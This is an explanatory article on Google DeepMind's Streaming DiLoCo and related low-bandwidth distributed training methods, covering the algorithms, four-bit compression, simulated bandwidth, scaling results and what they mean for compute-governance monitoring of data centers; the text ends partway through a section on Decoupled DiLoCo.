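# Streaming DiLoCo: low-bandwidth distributed training and compute governance

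## Why large models are trained in one place, and what DiLoCo changed

Streaming DiLoCo is a method for training one large language model on several distant groups of chips connected only by slow network links. It revises an earlier Google DeepMind method, DiLoCo (short for Distributed Low-Communication training), by sending the model's updates in parts, compressing them, and letting the chips keep computing while the updates are in transit. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research published the method in January 2025 in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*. They reported that it trained models of around a billion parameters to about the same quality as the standard method, using roughly a hundredth of the bandwidth.

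These savings also interested people who work on AI policy. In the newsletter *Import AI 398*, Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, pointed out that much AI policy treats monitoring large data centers as the key to controlling AI development, and argued that training across distant sites breaks this assumption. Clark imagined future models being trained on thousands of scattered computers that exchange information "below the waterline of the monitoring systems".

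That picture mixes two situations. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) ask policymakers to distinguish them. In distributed training, one developer trains a model across several distant sites. In decentralized training, many parties contribute chips and no one owns them all. DiLoCo and related methods help with both, but how much they help depends on what the chips have to send one another and how often.

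### Training steps and data parallelism

A language model is a very long list of numbers, its parameters, which together turn a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. Training adjusts these numbers in small steps. In each step the chips run a batch of text through the model, measure how badly it predicted (the loss), and compute the gradient: a list with one entry for every parameter, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. An optimizer then moves each parameter a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest version, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the rule is

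θ ← θ − η·g

where θ stands for the parameters, g for the gradient and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. A large run repeats this a great many times. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the training of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, at about 235,000 steps.

No single chip could process that much text in a useful time, so developers split each batch. The standard method is data parallelism, which Google's tutorial *Scale JAX training across multiple GPUs* describes. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model, called a replica, and receives its own slice of the batch. Each replica computes a gradient on its slice. An operation called an all-reduce then combines the gradients, here by averaging them, and gives every replica the result. All replicas apply this average, so they remain identical.

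The method is attractive because it is exact. The loss on a batch is the mean of the losses on its examples, so with M equal slices, the average of their gradients, (g₁ + … + g_M)/M, is the gradient of the whole batch. Apart from rounding, M replicas produce the same model as one enormous chip would. But no replica can take its next step until the gradients from all the others have arrived.

### What distance costs

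The bandwidth of a network link is the number of bits it carries per second. Its latency is the time a bit takes to get from one end to the other, and even the smallest message is delayed by that long.

Bandwidth is usually the harder constraint. A gradient has one entry for each of the model's parameters, so a model with a billion parameters, at the usual 32 bits per number, produces 32 gigabits at every step. Sending that over a link of one gigabit per second takes more than half a minute. According to Douillard and colleagues, training such a model on 25 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) with data parallelism takes about 40 minutes with unlimited bandwidth and 109 hours at one gigabit per second. At the slower speed, the chips compute for less than one percent of the time. Engineers call such a run "communication bound". Adding chips makes it worse because, as JAX's *How to Scale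 Your Model* explains, extra chips shorten the computation and add communication. Epoch AI calculates that over an ordinary consumer connection, with an upload speed of 60 megabits per second, one exchange for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about eight days and the full run some 5,000 years.

Network latency has a minimum that no amount of spending can reduce. Light in optical fiber takes about five microseconds per kilometer, so a network 4,800 kilometers long adds 24 milliseconds, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* Each connection along the way adds a further fixed delay, as Epoch researcher Ege Erdil explains in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. A run that exchanges gradients once every few seconds can tolerate these delays. But large models do not fit on one chip, so engineers also split the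 layers, and even single matrix multiplications, among neighboring chips, which must then exchange intermediate results within each step. To handle that traffic, the chips almost have to be in one building and connected by special cabling.

A rich developer can buy enough bandwidth to train across several sites, which weakens the case for using just one. Epoch AI examined a hypothetical run that trains a 72-trillion-parameter model with plain data parallelism across 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each batch would take about five seconds to process, and the sites would have to exchange gradients within a quarter of a second. That would require six petabits per second between neighboring sites, thirty times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable, yet the network would cost about $410 million, less than one percent of the cost of building the data centers. Companies have reason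 to consider spreading out training because a single site may not have enough electricity. The largest runs already drew well over 100 megawatts in 2025, Kryś and colleagues note, and projections for 2030 reach five gigawatts or more, which is hard to find in one place. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across several data centers, at distances the companies have not disclosed.

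So developers put chips together mainly because exchanging gradients at every step makes any other arrangement slow or expensive. A method that exchanges less data would make it easier to spread the chips out. It could reduce total traffic, which is the sum of all bits that replicas exchange over a training run, or peak bandwidth, which is the highest rate at which data must pass between them at any moment. Peak bandwidth determines how fast a link has to be, and it can stay the same even when total traffic falls a long way. If replicas of the billion-parameter model exchange their 32 gigabits once every 500 steps, total traffic drops 500-fold, but each exchange is still 32 gigabits, and on a slow link the chips wait for it just as long as before.

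### The original DiLoCo

The idea of exchanging less often came from work on mobile phones. McMahan, Moore and colleagues wanted to train models on data too private to leave people's devices (*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, 2016). In their scheme, federated learning, each device trains on its own data for a while and a server then averages the resulting models. Their algorithm, FedAvg, needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than exchanging gradients at every step.

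*Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little* (Stich, 2018) gave the same idea some theoretical support. It proved that for convex problems, where the loss has no poor local minima to get stuck in, occasional averaging converges at the same rate as averaging at every step. This can reduce the number of communication rounds by a factor of up to the square root of the number of steps, or 100 in a run of 10,000 steps. Neural network losses are not convex, so the proof is encouraging for them but does not apply. *Adaptive Federated Optimization* (2020) then generalized the averaging step. Its framework, FedOpt, treats the average change in the replicas' parameters as a gradient and passes it to a second optimizer.

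DiLoCo is FedOpt with particular choices for language models. In November 2023 Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, described two nested loops. In the inner loop, each replica starts from the same parameters and takes H ordinary training steps on its own share of the data, without contacting the others. H, the synchronization interval, was 500 in the main experiment. The inner optimizer is AdamW, the usual choice for language models, which adapts the step size of each parameter to the gradients that parameter has recently had. After H steps, replica m computes its outer gradient, the difference between its parameters at the last synchronization and its parameters now:

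Δ_m = θ_m(t−H) − θ_m(t)

The replicas average these differences into Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δ_M)/M, the only step in which they communicate. The outer loop then applies Δ to the old shared parameters, and every replica starts again from the result.

The old parameters come first in the subtraction so that Δ behaves like a gradient, something to step against. If the outer optimizer were plain SGD with a learning rate of 1, the new parameters would be θ(t−H) − Δ, which is just the average of the replicas' parameters, and the method would be FedAvg. DiLoCo uses SGD with Nesterov momentum instead. In the form common in software libraries, it keeps a running sum v of past outer gradients and updates

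v ← μv + Δ, then θ ← θ(t−H) − η(Δ + μv)

so that movement builds up in directions on which successive rounds agree. Douillard and colleagues settled on η = 0.7 and μ = 0.9 after plain SGD and Adam had both performed poorly in the outer loop.

This might not have worked, because the replicas drift apart as they train on different data for 500 steps, and the average of two good neural networks can be a bad one. But research on "linear mode connectivity" had given reason to try it, by finding that when networks share a starting point, the models on the straight line between them often all have low loss. DiLoCo keeps the replicas in that situation by frequently returning them to a shared starting point.

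The main test started with a small model of 150 million parameters, after 24,000 steps of ordinary training. Douillard and colleagues trained it for another 64,000 steps in several different ways and compared the resulting models' perplexity on text held back from training. Perplexity is, loosely, the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each prediction, so lower is better.

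| Continued training | Exchange between replicas | Time | Computation and data | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One replica | none | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Data parallelism, batch 8 times as large | every step | 1× | 8× | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo, 8 replicas | every 500 steps | 1× | 8× | 15.02 |
| One replica, 8 times as many steps | none | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

DiLoCo came out slightly ahead of data parallelism on the same computation, with 500 times less communication. However, the team tuned only the outer optimizer and left the other training settings alone, so a data-parallel run with settings chosen for its larger batch might have closed the gap. The last row of the table shows that spending the same computation on more steps in sequence gives a better model. DiLoCo makes training faster and allows it to be spread across locations, but loses some efficiency. *OpenDiLoCo*, an open-source replication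 that trained a model across two continents and four countries, concludes that the method is not necessarily a replacement for data parallelism, given its lower compute efficiency over a smaller number of steps.

In other experiments in the 2023 paper, exchanging updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9 percent. Randomly discarding half of all outer gradients, to imitate an unreliable network, raised it by 2.1 percent. Adding replicas beyond eight used more computation but barely improved perplexity, which was 15.02 with 8, 14.91 with 16 and 14.96 with 64. The largest model tested had 400 million parameters, about a thousandth of the size of the leading models at the time.

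DiLoCo still needs clusters, because each replica must run on closely connected chips in one place. With eight replicas, each site needs about an eighth of the total chips.

Streaming DiLoCo set out to fix two remaining problems with DiLoCo. DiLoCo still sends the whole model in one burst, so peak bandwidth is as high as in data parallelism even though total traffic is hundreds of times lower. The chips also stop computing while the burst travels. When the startup Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, over the internet, the model's replicas computed for about 38 minutes and then spent 7 minutes synchronizing, according to Epoch AI. The chips were therefore idle roughly 15 percent of the time, even though the outer gradients were already compressed to 8 bits per number.

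### Compute governance

Compute governance means overseeing AI development through the chips, data centers and computation it needs. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) base the case for it on four properties of computing hardware. The hardware is detectable because an AI supercomputer, when they wrote, held tens of thousands of chips, drew up to dozens of megawatts and sat in a building as large as several football fields. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas nobody can recall a published algorithm. It is quantifiable because one can count chips and measure their speed. Its supply chain is also concentrated, since TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML builds. They argue that these properties together let governments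 see who is developing advanced AI, influence who gets the means to do so, and enforce rules. Training over slow links puts detectability at risk, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls "the foundational premise of compute governance", though the chips remain as countable and their manufacture as concentrated as before. Sastry and colleagues noted this risk three months after the first DiLoCo paper. They wrote that AI clusters are typically concentrated in large data centers to limit communication overhead, and that major progress in communication-efficient training would let developers spread a run of the same size over several smaller sites, which are harder to identify.

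## How Streaming DiLoCo works

Streaming DiLoCo keeps DiLoCo's inner and outer loops, with the same two optimizers. The changes concern how much of the model the replicas exchange at once, how long they may take over it, and how many bits they spend on each number. At every training step, a replica goes through this routine:

1. It draws a batch of text, computes the gradient and takes an ordinary inner step.
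2. It checks whether a fragment (a subset of the model's layers) is due for synchronization. If so, it computes the outer gradient for those layers, compresses it, starts sending it and goes on training.
3. It checks whether the average for a fragment sent τ steps earlier is due. If so, it waits for any data still missing, passes the average to the outer optimizer and mixes the result into its current parameters.

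Streaming DiLoCo is the same as the original DiLoCo when it uses a single fragment and no delay, mixing or compression. Douillard and colleagues tested the three changes in ablations, experiments that vary one component to see how much it matters. They used a model with 500 million parameters and 18 layers, trained on 11 billion tokens of C4, a public collection of web text. They reported the loss. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a rise of 0.01 in loss increases perplexity by about one percent.

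### Sending the model in fragments

DiLoCo's outer optimizer updates each parameter separately, with momentum that depends only on that parameter's own past outer gradients, so the replicas don't have to update the whole model at once. Streaming DiLoCo gives each fragment p its own offset t_p, and the replicas synchronize that fragment at each step t where t − t_p is a multiple of H. The outer gradient is the same difference as in DiLoCo, restricted to the fragment's layers.

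With H = 100 and two fragments, the replicas might exchange one half of the model at steps 100, 200 and 300, and the other half at steps 150, 250 and 350. Every layer still trains for 100 steps between exchanges, so total traffic is the same as in DiLoCo. Peak bandwidth is lower because the replicas send only one fragment at a time. If each fragment has three of the model's 18 layers, each exchange covers a sixth of the layers.

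As a result, the replicas never all hold the same complete model at any one moment. The shared copy consists of fragments synchronized at different times, yet it performed slightly better than the alternatives. Douillard and colleagues measured a loss of 2.67 for the shared copy, 2.68 for the average of the replicas and 2.77 for a single replica.

Smaller fragments mean smaller bursts, but fragment size also affects how well the model learns. As a compromise, the team used three layers per fragment at every model size, so deeper models have more fragments. In their simulations, a 24-layer model with a billion parameters has eight fragments, and a 108-layer model with 100 billion has 36, with a burst about every second step.

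They also compared two ways of choosing the layers in a fragment. In the sequential pattern, the layers are neighbors, such as 1, 2 and 3. In the strided pattern, they are spread through the model, such as 1, 7 and 13. Striding gave a slightly lower loss at the chosen fragment size. It also helps with timing, because a model processes text from the first layer upward and so needs the early layers first in the next training step. A sequential fragment can consist entirely of early layers, all needed at once. Striding avoids this by putting the early layers in different fragments.

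Another 2024 method, FedPart, also exchanges part of the model in each round, but it freezes all the other layers in the meantime so that the replicas' updates fit together more easily. In an 18-layer model with three-layer fragments, only three layers train at any time, although the chips still have to run the text through all 18. Douillard and colleagues tried Streaming DiLoCo with and without freezing, and found that the lost training outweighed any benefit to merging. The loss was 3.21 with freezing and 2.67 without it, or a perplexity of about 25 against 14.5.

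A very small H makes the outer gradients small and noisy, and Streaming DiLoCo handled this better than DiLoCo. At large H, the two methods behaved similarly.

### Training while the updates travel

Splitting the model into fragments makes each burst of data smaller, but the chips would still stop and wait for it. The second change lets them continue training for τ inner steps (the overlap delay) while the data are in transit. The replicas exchange as many bits as before, but the chips spend less time waiting, so compute utilization rises. A slower link is also enough because each burst has more time to arrive.

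The difficulty is that the replica has meanwhile gone on changing the same fragment. The average that arrives describes where the replicas stood τ steps ago, and engineers call such an update stale. Streaming DiLoCo applies the outer optimizer to the old shared parameters, which gives θ_global, and then blends the result with the replica's own current parameters:

θ ← α·θ_local + (1−α)·θ_global

At α = 1 the replica keeps its own version of the fragment and uses nothing from the other replicas. At α = 0 it replaces its version with the shared one and loses the updates made to those layers during the delay. At α = 0.5 it averages the two. This keeps some of the recent training, but the replicas are no longer identical after synchronizing, because averaging only halves the differences between them.

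Douillard and colleagues varied the delay τ from 1 to 20 steps, with α at 0 and at 0.5. The loss rose by less than 0.2 percent for delays of up to ten steps, but they advise using at most five because longer delays hardly improved compute utilization in their simulation of a 100-billion-parameter model. Their main experiments used a delay of one step.

The delay can differ between replicas. In a run with two replicas, the team kept τ = 1 for one and raised it for the other, as one might for a site with slower chips, and found little harm up to five steps. This gives only a few steps of slack, and the replicas still train in lockstep, as *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) points out, so one that fails or falls far behind can hold up all the rest.

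An outside test suggests that the overlap may depend on synchronizing the model in fragments. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the overlap without fragments or compression. Google had released no code, so the group confirmed the details with the Streaming DiLoCo team. With 1.5 billion parameters and a five-step delay, training broke down after about 900 steps at H = 100, and after about 500 steps at H = 30 with the outer learning rate from Google's paper. The group concluded that fragments are crucial for tolerating stale updates. That is plausible, since synchronizing a fragment disturbs only a few layers at a time, while a full synchronization shifts the whole model at once. But these were two runs by a group with a rival method, and they do not contradict Google's results, which came from models synchronized in fragments.

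The same group also found that, in practice, a short delay helps little on a slow connection. At 200 megabits per second, a five-step delay raised compute utilization only from 53 to 54 percent, and at 100 megabits per second utilization stayed at 36 percent. If an exchange takes as long as a hundred training steps, a five-step delay lets only one-twentieth of it overlap with training.

### Eager updates

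Within weeks, some of the same Google researchers took up this problem in *Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo* (Kale, Douillard and Donchev, 2025), which extended the overlap to a whole inner phase. A replica finishes its H steps, sends its outer gradient and immediately starts the next H steps. The average of the replicas' outer gradients only has to arrive by the end of those next steps.

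Simply applying the average one phase late worked badly. But each replica already has one up-to-date piece of information, namely its own latest outer gradient. The "eager" version uses this in place of the replica's old contribution to the average:

Δ̃_m = (1/M) · [Δ_m(t) + Σ_j≠m Δ_j(t−H)]

Here M is the number of replicas. The replica's own term is current, and the other replicas' terms are H steps old. Kale and colleagues compared the options on a 500-million-parameter model with two replicas and H = 30, where one training step takes 0.08 seconds.

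| Overlap | Time an exchange may take | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 s | 2.67 |
| One inner step | 0.08 s | 2.67 |
| One inner phase, late average | 2.4 s | 3.01 |
| One inner phase, late average, lower outer learning rate | 2.4 s | 2.73 |
| One inner phase, eager | 2.4 s | 2.69 |
| Two inner phases, eager | 4.8 s | 2.73 |

Eager updates thus give an exchange 30 times as long to finish as a one-step overlap does, while raising the loss by 0.02. They also worked without fragments. In a separate comparison, the loss was 2.69 when the replicas synchronized the whole model at once and 2.71 when they used fragments. So overlap does not always require fragments, at least at this size and with this way of merging.

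Eager updates work best with two replicas, however, because half of each average is then fresh. With 16 replicas, only a sixteenth is fresh, and each replica applies a slightly different update, so the replicas drift apart. *LACCO* (Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on a model with 134 million parameters. With two replicas, eager updates gave a loss of 2.946, almost equal to DiLoCo's 2.941. With 16, eager updates gave 3.445, compared with 3.353 for the plain late average and 3.143 for DiLoCo.

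The same paper proposes LACCO, which keeps two versions of the model and trains them in turn, so that one version's update can travel while the other trains. All replicas then apply the same update. LACCO reached 3.154 with 16 replicas, close to DiLoCo, but it requires storing a second set of parameters and optimizer data. The model was small, but the result matters for hiding slow communication among many sites, because the eager method's good results come from runs with two.

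### Four bits per number

The third change is to send each number in the outer gradients using fewer bits, which lowers both total traffic and peak bandwidth. Computers usually store a decimal number as a sign, an exponent and a mantissa, which together stand for ±(1 + mantissa) × 2^exponent. The exponent gives the rough size and the mantissa the finer digits. Streaming DiLoCo sends outer gradients in a format called E3M0, which has one bit for the sign, three for the exponent and none for the mantissa, so every number becomes either zero or plus or minus a power of two.

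Three exponent bits can distinguish only eight sizes, including zero. *eXmY* (Agrawal, Hedlund and Hechtman, 2024), the Google paper that introduced this family of formats, makes the most of them by storing the largest exponent once for each block of numbers. If the largest size available in a block is 1, the others are 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/64, and anything much smaller becomes zero.

Douillard and colleagues found that rounding from 32 bits to four did not affect the loss or the score on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense. They also tried saving bandwidth by setting some entries of the outer gradient to zero and sending only the rest. This gave significantly worse results, especially when they chose the entries at random.

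Part of the explanation is that rounding keeps some information about nearly every parameter, while dropping an entry loses all of it. Within the range of the format, a rounded entry keeps its sign and changes by at most a third of its value. In *Natural Compression for Distributed Deep Learning*, Horváth, Ho and colleagues (2019) had studied randomly rounding each entry up or down to a power of two, with probabilities chosen so that the result is right on average. They proved that the expected squared error is at most 1/8 of the squared length of the original vector.

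Dropping entries does much worse on this measure. Cutting 32 bits per entry to an average of four would mean keeping one entry in eight and multiplying it by eight so that the average stays correct. The expected squared error is then seven times the squared length, which is 56 times the bound for rounding. The proof does not strictly cover E3M0, because Horváth and colleagues use eight exponent bits and so never run out of range, but it does show why losing the mantissa does so little harm.

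Rounding also does less harm to outer gradients because they are updates to the parameters. An error in an outer gradient affects one update, averaging over replicas dilutes it, and later training can correct it. A finished model, by contrast, has to work with its rounded parameters as they are. When Agrawal and colleagues rounded the parameters in the feed-forward layers of PaLM 2 S, a Google language model, to powers of two, its score on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test, dropped from 84 to 65.

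The replicas use four bits only for sending. They convert the numbers they receive back to 32 bits and add them up at that precision, which Douillard and colleagues consider important for stability. For example, the average of 1 and 1/4 is 5/8, which E3M0 cannot represent, so storing the result in four bits would add a second rounding error. Compression also worked well with overlap. Kale and colleagues found that it changed the loss by at most 0.12 percent with either one-step overlap or eager updates.

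Later work found that dropping entries can work very well if the replicas eventually send what they left out. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, agree that DiLoCo performs poorly when replicas send only the largest entries. In their method, SparseLoCo, each replica saves what it did not send and adds it to the next round's outer gradient, a technique known as error feedback. This running remainder replaces the outer optimizer's momentum. On a 512-million-parameter model with eight replicas and H = 15, they sent about three percent of the entries at two bits each and reached a loss of 2.70, against 2.76 for DiLoCo and 2.69 for data parallelism. Each message shrank from 512 megabytes to 17, so compression can go further than four bits per number.

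### Where the factor of 400 comes from

Douillard and colleagues report that their full method exchanges 400 times fewer bits than data parallelism. A simplified calculation reproduces this figure. It assumes that the model has a billion parameters in 24 layers, split into eight fragments of three layers, that H = 100, and that data parallelism sends its gradients at 16 bits per number.

| Over 100 training steps | Data parallelism | Streaming DiLoCo |
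|---|---|---|
| Bits per number | 16 | 4 |
| Times each parameter's update is sent | 100 | 1 |
| Total traffic | 1,600 gigabits | 4 gigabits |
| Size of one burst | 16 gigabits | 0.5 gigabits |

The factor of 400 is therefore the product of 100 from the synchronization interval and 4 from the lower precision. Fragments and overlap don't affect it. It would be 800 if the baseline used 32-bit gradients. The bursts shrink by a factor of 32, which is the product of 8 from the fragments and 4 from the precision. The paper gives the reduction in peak bandwidth as a factor of 8, which counts only the fragments.

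Overlapping communication with training still helps in this example. A burst of half a gigabit takes half a second on a link of one gigabit per second. The paper assumes that a training step takes 0.1 seconds for a model of this size, so with a delay of one step, training continues during a fifth of the transfer and the chips sit idle for the remaining 0.4 seconds. With a delay of five steps, training continues during the whole transfer.

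This calculation assumes that the parameters are spread evenly across the layers, and it ignores the route data take between replicas. Douillard and colleagues instead estimated bandwidth with a simulator that tracks each layer's computation and communication separately.

### The cost in memory

Streaming DiLoCo needs less bandwidth than data parallelism but more memory. In data parallelism, the chips store three numbers for every parameter: the parameter itself and two running averages that the Adam family of optimizers needs. DiLoCo, with or without streaming, also stores the shared copy of the parameter from the last synchronization and the outer optimizer's momentum. That makes five numbers instead of three, or about 66 percent more.

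The chips need the two additional numbers only during synchronization, and streaming synchronizes one fragment at a time. The numbers for the other fragments can stay in the computer's ordinary memory, which is cheaper and more plentiful than the fast memory attached to the chips. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 108 layers, Douillard and colleagues calculate that the additional numbers for a three-layer fragment add 20 gigabytes to the 1,117 already in fast memory, or about 2 percent.

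Moving a fragment between a chip's memory and ordinary memory also takes time. The Streaming DiLoCo paper estimates less than 10 milliseconds, but it assumes a speed of 2 terabytes per second, which is roughly how fast an Nvidia H100 chip reads its own memory. The connection to ordinary memory is far slower. Kopyshevskiy and colleagues assume 3 gigabytes per second in their timing model, and at that speed 20 gigabytes would take almost seven seconds over a single connection. In practice, a model this large is spread across many chips, and each moves only its own share. The synchronization schedule is also fixed in advance, so the transfer can begin before the chips need the data.

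## Bandwidth saved, model quality and later scaling

Douillard and colleagues at Google used a simulator to estimate how much bandwidth Streaming DiLoCo needs for models of a hundred billion parameters and more. They describe these results as "only a simulation of what we expect to happen in practice". To measure model quality, they trained models of up to four billion parameters. This didn't require a slow link, because the replicas do the same arithmetic whether an exchange takes a millisecond or a minute, as long as the delay is the same number of training steps.

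### Simulated bandwidth

The table gives the bandwidth between sites, in gigabits per second, at which chips would spend 95 percent of their time computing. All the DiLoCo versions synchronize each parameter every 100 steps.

| Simulated method | 1 billion parameters | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 222.3 | 268.3 | 390.7 |
| DiLoCo | 23.3 | 33.9 | 49.4 |
| DiLoCo with fragments | 16.0 | 13.3 | 11.0 |
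| With fragments and overlap | 9.1 | 6.2 | 5.2 |
| With fragments, overlap and four-bit numbers | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

At 100 billion parameters, the full Streaming DiLoCo method needs about 1/355 of the bandwidth of data parallelism. The original DiLoCo needs about an eighth, even though it exchanges 100 times less data, because it sends everything in one burst. At 16 bits per number, a model of this size produces 1,600 gigabits per exchange. Data parallelism has to move that much in every 4.9-second step, which takes at least 330 gigabits per second. DiLoCo moves it only once every 490 seconds, but to keep the chips busy 95 percent of the time, the transfer has to finish in about 26 seconds. That takes roughly 60 gigabits per second, close to the simulated figure. If the developer let the chips sit idle half the time, DiLoCo would need only 3 gigabits per second, against 184 for data parallelism.

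The bandwidth needed rises with model size for data parallelism and the original DiLoCo, but falls for the streaming versions. Douillard and colleagues explain this by the "square-cube law" of distributed training. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ operations, but each matrix has only n² entries to send. Larger models therefore spend longer on each step, which leaves more time for an exchange to finish in the background.

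Splitting larger models into more fragments also lowers the bandwidth they need. Between one billion and 100 billion parameters, the simulated step becomes 49 times longer, but a fragment becomes only about 22 times larger because the number of fragments rises from eight to 36. If both models had eight, the fragment would grow 100-fold and the bandwidth needed would go up.

There is also a limit to how far the required bandwidth can fall. At four bits per number, the replicas of a 100-billion-parameter model have to send 400 gigabits every 490 seconds, an average of 0.8 gigabits per second. Better scheduling can't lower this average, and using more chips can raise it. If five times as many chips cut each training step to about one second, the average would be 4 gigabits per second.

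Mixture-of-experts models are harder to train this way because they save computation by using only some of their parameters for each token, but the replicas still have to exchange all of them. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 35 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token, by the Google team's count. In the simulation, Streaming DiLoCo keeps the chips almost fully busy on this model at 4 gigabits per second, while data parallelism needs about a terabit per second to do the same. The simulation covers only the network links between sites.

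### Loss in trained models

Douillard and colleagues trained models of seven sizes on C4, mostly with two replicas. They used roughly 20 training tokens per parameter, the "Chinchilla-optimal" amount, which is meant to give the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. With H = 100, the smallest model, at 35 million parameters, had a loss of 3.56, against 3.51 for data parallelism. The losses were 2.50 and 2.49 at one billion parameters, and 2.26 and 2.25 at four billion. At four billion parameters, perplexity was still about one percent higher than with data parallelism, and the HellaSwag score was slightly lower, at 59.0 percent against 59.6. With H = 30, the billion-parameter model did marginally better than data parallelism, with a loss of 2.48, but the team did not train a four-billion-parameter model with that setting.

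Developers now usually train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. The team therefore trained a billion-parameter model on up to 250 billion tokens of Dolma, another public text collection, with H = 100.

| Training tokens | Data parallelism, loss | Streaming DiLoCo, 2 replicas | Streaming DiLoCo, 4 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 billion | 2.67 | 2.66 | 2.73 |
| 100 billion | 2.52 | 2.51 | 2.54 |
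| 250 billion | 2.45 | 2.45 | 2.47 |

With two replicas, Streaming DiLoCo matched data parallelism throughout. On multiple-choice tests after 250 billion tokens, it was slightly ahead on HellaSwag and PIQA and about two points behind on ARC-Easy. Four replicas did worse, though the gap narrowed with longer training. The four-replica runs also doubled the total batch size and halved the number of steps, so they finished about twice as fast. Their higher loss may come from the larger batch as well as the additional replicas.

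The 400-fold reduction in total traffic comes from the same experiments. For 25 billion tokens, the paper lists 441 "terabytes" for data parallelism and 1.10 for Streaming DiLoCo, but the unit should almost certainly be terabits. The run's 40 minutes of computation amount to 24,000 steps at 0.1 seconds each, and data parallelism would send 16 gigabits per step, or 384 terabits in all. The paper also gives a time of 109 hours for data parallelism at one gigabit per second. A link of that speed would carry about 392 terabits in 109 hours, but would need 980 hours to carry 441 terabytes. The ratio of 400 is the same in either unit. The team calculates that Streaming DiLoCo would finish the run in 53 minutes on the same link.

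### How the cost changes with size and replicas

Two replicas are few for a method meant to spread training widely. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) studied larger numbers of replicas by fitting scaling laws, formulas that predict the results of large training runs from those of small ones. Several of them had also worked on Streaming DiLoCo, but this study used the original DiLoCo, with H = 30. They searched for the best learning rates and batch size separately for each method, which the 2023 comparison had not done. For models of four and ten billion parameters, where such a search would have taken too much compute, they used settings predicted by the scaling laws.

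The table shows how far DiLoCo's loss was above or below that of data parallelism, with the percentages recalculated from the published losses.

| Parameters | Data parallelism, loss | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | 2.653 | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.8% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
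| 4 billion | 2.224 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not trained |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not trained |

Up to 2.4 billion parameters, DiLoCo improved steadily relative to data parallelism, regardless of the number of replicas. The fitted curves imply that DiLoCo should overtake data parallelism at about four billion parameters with four replicas, and at around ten billion with eight. But with four replicas, it was still 0.3 percent behind at ten billion. This difference is small enough that imperfect settings could explain it. With one replica, two ways of predicting the settings gave losses of 2.086 and 2.103 at ten billion parameters, a larger gap than any between DiLoCo and data parallelism at that size. Still, the result is a reason for caution about extending the curves to models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

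Even with one replica, which has no others to exchange updates with, DiLoCo gave a lower loss than ordinary training at every size. This improvement came solely from applying the outer optimizer every 30 steps. Part of DiLoCo's good performance therefore comes from a better optimizer, which a developer with a single data center could also use. Compared with using one replica, splitting the training across more replicas raised the loss at every size up to 2.4 billion parameters. At that size the loss was 2.317 with one replica, 2.323 with two and 2.351 with eight. At ten billion parameters, one and two replicas had the same loss.

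DiLoCo also tolerates larger batches. For a ten-billion-parameter model, the best batch size with two replicas is about three times the best size for data parallelism, according to the fitted curves. Larger batches mean fewer steps for the same text, so a developer with enough chips can finish sooner and the replicas need fewer exchanges. The reduction in exchanges probably explains how Charles and colleagues could report over 100 times less communication with only 30 steps between exchanges.

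The researchers also varied the synchronization interval from 1 to 300 steps. Synchronizing at every step gave the worst results. Above one step, longer intervals raised the loss, but less in larger models. The best outer learning rate depended on the interval and the number of replicas and hardly at all on model size, so developers can find it with small runs. Longer intervals save a lot of bandwidth. In a simulation of the original DiLoCo on Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3, raising the interval from 100 to 300 steps cut the bandwidth needed for 95 percent compute utilization from 33.9 to 13.3 gigabits per second.

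### Decoupled DiLoCo

Using more sites also makes it more likely that one of them fails or slows down, and in Streaming DiLoCo the others then have to wait. Google's next version, which the team described in April 2026 in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, lets each replica train at its own pace. A central synchronizer, running on ordinary processors and not on AI chips, keeps the shared copy of the model. It works as follows:

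1. After every step, each replica reports how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed since its last update.
2. When a fragment is due, the synchronizer waits for a minimum number of replicas to report. This number is called the quorum, and in most of the experiments it was one.
3. The synchronizer then waits a little longer, for a "grace window", so that slower replicas can take part. The window uses only time left over before the exchange would start to delay training.
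4. It collects the fragment from the replicas that have reported, combines their changes in a weighted average, applies the outer optimizer and sends back the result.

A replica that has failed simply drops out of the average and gets up-to-date parameters when it returns. The weight of each replica is

w = tokens × (tokens / steps)

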